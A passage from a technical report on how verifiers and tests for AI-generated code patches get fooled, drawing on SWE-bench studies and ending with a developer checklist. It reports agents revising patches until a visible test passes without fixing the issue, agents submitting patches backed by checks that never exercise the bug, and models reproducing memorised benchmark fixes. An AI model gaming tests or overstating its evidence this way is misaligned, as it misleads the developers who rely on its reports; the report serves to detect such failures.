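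Past that point, another attempt may be a better use of the money. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 three times at each effort level on a particle physics analysis. Sessions at the default level, medium, cost $34 on average and scored between 8% and 89% of an expert's result, with a mean of 36%. Sessions at the maximum level cost $69 on average and had a mean score of 38%. Two default sessions therefore cost about as much as one maximum session, and the better of two drawn from those three would score about 63% on average. Three sessions are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the figure assumes that the system picks the better result.

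## Detecting when a verifier has been fooled

A system can get higher scores from its verifier without submitting better patches. Choosing the top-scoring patch from a large set favours patches that the verifier scores too highly, and an agent that revises a patch until a test passes may fix only what that test checks. Developers usually look for both problems by grading patches on a benchmark, but the benchmark's tests also accept some wrong patches and reject some correct ones.

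### Why a new generator needs a new measurement

Program repair tools had this selection problem before language models existed. They generated many small changes to a program and looked for one that passed its tests. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of two such tools in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When a tool stopped at an early passing patch, it produced fewer correct repairs if it had a larger set of possible changes to search.

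Language models write correct code far more often, so those ratios no longer apply, but the risk still depends on the generator. Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. Iyengar looked at wrong programs and found that tests accepted a larger share of those written by stronger models. Across 17 models, that share had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the model's accuracy.

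Both can be true because most of a weak model's programs are wrong to begin with. In this invented example, each model writes 1,000 programs and the tests accept every correct one:

| Generator | Correct | Wrong | Wrong and accepted | Share of wrong programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 100 | 900 | 45 | 5% | 31% |
| Strong model | 800 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 7% |

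The strong model's mistakes are six times as likely to pass, but it makes so few that its accepted programs are still much more reliable.

A developer who measured the false-accept rate on the weak model and reused it for the strong one would expect about 1% of accepted programs to be wrong, when the actual figure is 7%. The gap is wider on hard tasks, where a system relies most on extra attempts. Suppose the strong model succeeds only 10% of the time on some task, and the tests still accept 30% of its wrong programs. Then 73% of its accepted programs are wrong, while the developer using the old rate would expect 31%.

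Stronger models' remaining mistakes are probably subtler. Stroebl and colleagues read ten programs that passed the original tests but failed a larger set. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they used only whole numbers. Another program failed on an empty list. Weak tests contributed too. On 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct.

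The wrongly accepted programs also followed the prompt's instructions on naming style, line length or level of commenting less often than correct programs did. Style violations could therefore be an easily checked warning sign, although harder exercises may cause both the violations and the errors.

### Resetting the threshold

If a verifier gives scores, the developer can adjust its passing threshold for a new generator. This worked for the reward models that Iyengar tested on mathematics answers from two Llama models. Each generator had its own threshold, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The separate thresholds were useful because the reward models generally gave higher scores to the larger model's answers, whether right or wrong.

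A pass/fail test has no threshold to reset, so the developer has to write better tests or add another verifier. A judge that answers only yes or no has the same limitation, and in Li's experiments, judges accepted more wrong patches from stronger agents. Even when a verifier gives scores, the developer needs graded attempts by the new generator to find the new threshold, so upgrading the generator requires another pilot with either kind of verifier.

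The kinds of mistakes a verifier makes can change, as well as the number. Wu and colleagues cite a study that re-tested nine patch checkers on 1,988 patches from the repair tool PraPR. All the patches passed the available tests, but only 83 were correct. Trained classifiers and similarity-based checkers did worse on this set than on the patches used in earlier evaluations.

### Revising a patch until a test passes

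A generated test becomes less informative once the agent has used it to revise the patch. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured this on TDD-Bench Verified, which contains 449 of the SWE-bench Verified issues. For each issue, Agentless supplied one patch and another system, e-Otter++, wrote a reproduction test.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed their generated tests, but 50 of them (21.8%) failed the benchmark's withheld tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of the 176 patches that passed their generated tests (33.0%) failed the withheld ones. Some of these failures were due to bad generated tests. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) reports that only 63.0% of the tests e-Otter++ generated with Claude failed on the buggy code and passed on the developers' fix. Ahmed and colleagues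 did not separate faults in the tests from faults in the patches.

They then tried to repair the patches that had failed their generated tests:

1. A critic model reads the results of running the test on the original and patched code, and decides whether the patch or the test needs to change.
2. The model revises whichever one the critic chose.
3. If the test now fails on the original code and passes on the patched code, the loop ends.
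4. Otherwise, the system keeps the revision only if it improves a score. The score gives equal weight to failing on the original code, passing on the patched code, and the share of changed lines that the test runs.
5. The system repeats these steps up to 15 times.

With Claude, the loop got 22 more patches to pass, but 14 of them failed the withheld tests. This raised the share of passing patches that failed those tests to 25.5% (64 of 251). With GPT-4o, the loop also got 22 more patches to pass, but 13 of them failed the withheld tests, which raised the share to 35.9% (71 of 198).

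Claude gained eight correct patches, but the net gain was only five issues out of 449. One of the eight issues already had a patch that passed the benchmark's reproduction tests, and the loop broke two patches that had previously resolved their issues.

Revision is not the only cause of the high error rate among the newly passing patches. The loop ran only on issues where the first patch had failed its generated test, and these issues were probably harder than average or had worse tests. A fairer comparison would use the same amount of computation to generate new patches for those issues.

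A revised patch can pass a generated test but mishandle cases the test doesn't cover, as one Django example shows. The admin site displayed stored JSON data in Python's format, with single quotation marks instead of double ones. The generated test checked the example from the issue, `{"foo": "bar"}`. The revised patch converted values to JSON and displayed the empty-value placeholder if the conversion failed. It passed the generated test but failed the withheld test, which included a value that can't be converted to JSON and required the site to display it in its original form.

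Ahmed and colleagues tested a possible remedy, hiding the test from the model, in two steps. They first withheld the test's code, then also withheld hints such as the suspected buggy line. In the second step, the model was told only that the test had not yet gone from failing to passing.

| Information during revision | Claude: newly passing | Claude: wrong | GPT-4o: newly passing | GPT-4o: wrong |
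|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test code and hints | 22 | 14 | 22 | 13 |
| Hints only | 18 | 13 | 17 | 12 |
| Neither | 14 | 8 | 16 | 11 |

Hiding information reduced the number of patches that passed, but most of the newly passing ones were still wrong. The numbers are too small to rank the three versions, though they show that repeated pass/fail feedback is enough for a model to produce patches that pass a test without fixing the issue.

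Better reproduction tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. When the benchmark's own reproduction tests were revealed during revision, 13 of the 223 Claude patches that passed them broke regression tests, as did 22 of the 194 GPT-4o patches. A system therefore needs regression tests even with a good reproduction test.

Low test coverage is a modest warning sign. For Claude's patches that passed both the generated and withheld tests, the generated test ran an average of 95% of the changed lines, compared with 90% for patches that passed only the generated test. The medians differed more, at 100% and below 80%. Changed lines that no test has run are a good place for a reviewer to start.

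### How much of an agent's testing exercises the bug

Agents also test their patches without being told to, and a passing result can prove very little. Suppose a date-formatting function ignores the user's regional settings, and the agent writes a test that checks only that the function returns text. That test would pass both before and after the fix.

A July 2026 audit, *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, measured how common this is. The researchers ran GPT-5.6-sol on 110 tasks, half of them from SWE-bench Verified, and recorded every check the agent ran after its first edit to the code. They then repeated each check on the original buggy code and on the developers' fix. They could compare 2,548 passing checks across all these versions:

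| Result on the buggy code | Result on the developers' fix | Number of checks | What the check establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | 1,007 | The patch changes the behaviour in a way that the developers' fix shares |
| Fails | Fails | 370 | The patch changes the behaviour, but the check would reject the developers' fix |
| Passes | Passes | 1,141 | The patch has not broken this behaviour |
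| Passes | Fails | 30 | The check expects something that the developers' fix changed |

46.0% of the passing checks did not distinguish the patched code from the buggy code. Most of these still had some value as regression tests, but they are a greater concern when an attempt has no better evidence that its patch works. When the agent worked without reminders or feedback, 23.8% of attempts ended with a submitted patch and passing checks, none of which had failed on the buggy code. On a set of 20 tasks, the figure was 18.9% for GPT-5.6-sol and 40.5% for GPT-5.6-terra.

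A developer can run the comparison with the buggy code without knowing the correct fix. In the experiment, it took a median of 11 seconds per attempt. Telling the agent the result reduced the share of attempts with no bug-specific evidence to 13.6%, compared with 21.4% when it got only a general reminder to think about what its checks covered. But the resolve rate was almost the same, at 66.8% with the feedback and 66.0% with the reminder.

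The results may be more useful for choosing among patches than for improving them. Adding measures of evidence quality to a model that predicted which attempts would succeed raised its AUC from 0.52 to 0.69. This is only a correlation, and it may arise partly because easy bugs are easier to test. The researchers also did not use the evidence to select patches. Still, a selector that counts an agent's passing tests should treat those that also pass on the original code as regression tests only.

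Of the checks that failed on the buggy code, 26.9% also failed on the developers' fix, usually because they depended on details of the agent's own patch. If a system ran such a check on patches from other attempts, it could reject a correct patch because it solved the problem differently.

### Errors in the grading tests

A developer needs reliable labels to find out whether a verifier has been fooled. SWE-bench's labels come from tests that maintainers wrote for their own fixes, and a different patch can pass those tests without resolving the issue.

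In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for incorrect patches that had passed the original tests among submissions to the SWE-bench leaderboards. They had GPT-4o write extra tests and ran them on the maintainers' fix and each passing patch. When the results differed, two researchers read the code to decide whether the original tests had missed an error.

One issue in seaborn, a charting library, called for a function that fits a curve to x and y values to handle missing data. A patch from IBM's agent dropped the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. The patch passed the original test, which removed values from both lists, but failed when only an x value was missing.

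The researchers found inadequate tests for 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 23 in SWE-bench Lite, a total of 36 different tasks because 13 are in both. Of the 584 patches that had passed the tests for the 26 Verified tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong.

Yu and colleagues also found faults in the program that reads the test results. If a test's entry in the log covered two lines, the program could record a comment as the test's name and miss the real test. Correcting this exposed 79 wrongly passed patches on Verified and 64 on Lite, some of which the new tests had also caught. Altogether, they identified 345 wrong patches that the leaderboards had counted as correct. Correcting the labels changed the rank of 24.4% of the entries on the Verified leaderboard, and the first- and second-place systems became tied.

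Other methods find different errors. Wu and colleagues describe a study called PatchDiff, which examined 877 passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified. Running all the projects' available tests, instead of only those selected for grading, showed that 68 patches were wrong. Generated tests found 260 patches that behaved differently from the maintainers' fix, but a difference isn't necessarily an error. The researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct, but could not decide on the other 51.

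Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. SWE-ABS wrote stronger tests for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, then revised or removed the new tests for 53 tasks because they were tied to details of the maintainers' fix. The revised set rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, though some of these rejections may also be mistakes.

#### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI looked mainly for wrongly rejected patches. In February 2026 it reported an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks. The tests required a particular implementation in 35.5% of the audited tasks and checked behaviour that the description didn't mention in 18.8%.

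For example, one issue was a request for the code checker pylint to read type hints when drawing diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem without creating that function fails. In another case, the maintainers fixed three bugs in a sympy function and the tests covered all three, but the task description covered only one.

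These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for its model. But about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16%) are faulty even if all the others are sound. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to the benchmark, labels it "Flawed" and gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of tasks have errors.

Such tests distort coverage as well as the resolve rate. With enough attempts at the pylint issue, one patch might happen to use the name `get_annotation`. The task would then count as solvable when coverage is measured, but a verifier working only from the issue would have no basis for choosing that patch over other correct ones. Part of the gap between a selector and perfect selection may therefore come from lucky guesses that no verifier could be expected to identify.

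#### Patches from memory

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the tasks and solutions. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the Django username fix shown near the start of this report. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In its reasoning for one of them, the model recalled the name of a required parameter from Django's release notes.

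OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified after concluding that gains on it no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software development. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation.

In selection experiments, the judge may also have memorised the maintainers' fix. It could then identify a matching patch without analysing why it works, an advantage it wouldn't have on a new issue. Comparing several selectors on the same patches doesn't remove this effect if their judges were trained on different data. A developer should repeat the comparison on issues newer than all the models involved.

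### Would a maintainer merge it?

A patch can pass even good tests without meeting all of a project's requirements. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, written by agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents could not respond to review comments as a human contributor would, so some of the rejected patches may have needed only small changes.

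Newer benchmarks include this standard in their grading. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, released FrontierCode in June 2026. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe it as a test of whether a maintainer would merge the change, and report a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a patch must satisfy withheld tests and a checklist, written by maintainers, that covers correct behaviour, regressions, clean builds, style and the project's conventions. Cognition kept the same standard in FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026.

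A gain in the resolve rate may not mean an equal gain in usable patches. If a selector raises the resolve rate from 70% to 76% and maintainers would merge half of the passing patches in both cases, the share of tasks with a usable patch rises from 35% to 38%. The selector could also change the proportion they would merge. One that reads the code may favour cleaner patches, but counting passing tests doesn't measure how clean a patch is. Maintainers can check for this effect with a blind review of the selected patches and patches picked at random from the same candidates.

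### Checks to run

A developer who has built a selector can look for these problems in the following order.

1. Test the selected patches with tests that had no part in writing or choosing them. Withhold both the code of these tests and their results until the system has made its choice. Have a separate run write them from the issue, without access to any candidate patch, because tests written after seeing wrong code tend to detect fewer faults. If revision increases the number of patches that pass the visible tests but not the number that pass the withheld ones, the agent is fitting its patches to the visible tests. Once a developer has used the withheld tests to adjust the system, they need replacing.

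2. Measure the false-accept rate separately for each generator, and for easy and hard tasks. A single average can mislead badly. On GPQA, Iyengar found that average error rates predicted a gain of 10.0 points from using nine judge calls instead of one on 64 candidate answers, when the real gain was 4.8. Small groups give only rough estimates, especially if many of the wrong patches come from the same task.

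3. Plot best@k and coverage against the number of candidates, along with the result of random choice. Suppose random choice resolves 40% of tasks. With four candidates, the selector resolves 52% and coverage is 60%. With sixteen, the selector resolves 50% and coverage is 72%. The extra attempts produced more correct patches, but the verifier gave higher scores to new wrong ones. A widening gap alone is weaker evidence, since it can come just from rising coverage. A fall in best@k that persists when the developer resamples the attempts is a reason to use fewer candidates or change the verifier.

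4. Read the patches that got the highest scores but failed the grading tests. Sort them into verifier mistakes, faulty grading tests and cases where the issue doesn't settle the matter. It helps to have at least two reviewers and to let them answer "uncertain". In one study that Wu and colleagues cite, five developers assessed each of 189 patches and agreed unanimously on only 118. Reviewers should also read some top-scoring patches that passed, since the grading tests may have missed an error that fooled the verifier too. A shared pattern, such as a confident closing message or a test that checks very little, shows what to fix.

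5. Confirm that nothing derived from the grading tests or the maintainers' fix reaches the selector. This includes prompts, checklists, stored lessons and thresholds tuned on the same tasks. The verifier in *SWE-World*, for example, read both the fix and the tests. The agent's environment can leak answers as well. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes any repository history later than the issue, because that history contains the human solution. A simple test is to run the complete system on a new issue before anyone has written a fix or a grading test for it. If any part of the selector cannot run without them, the benchmark result does not show how well it will work in practice.
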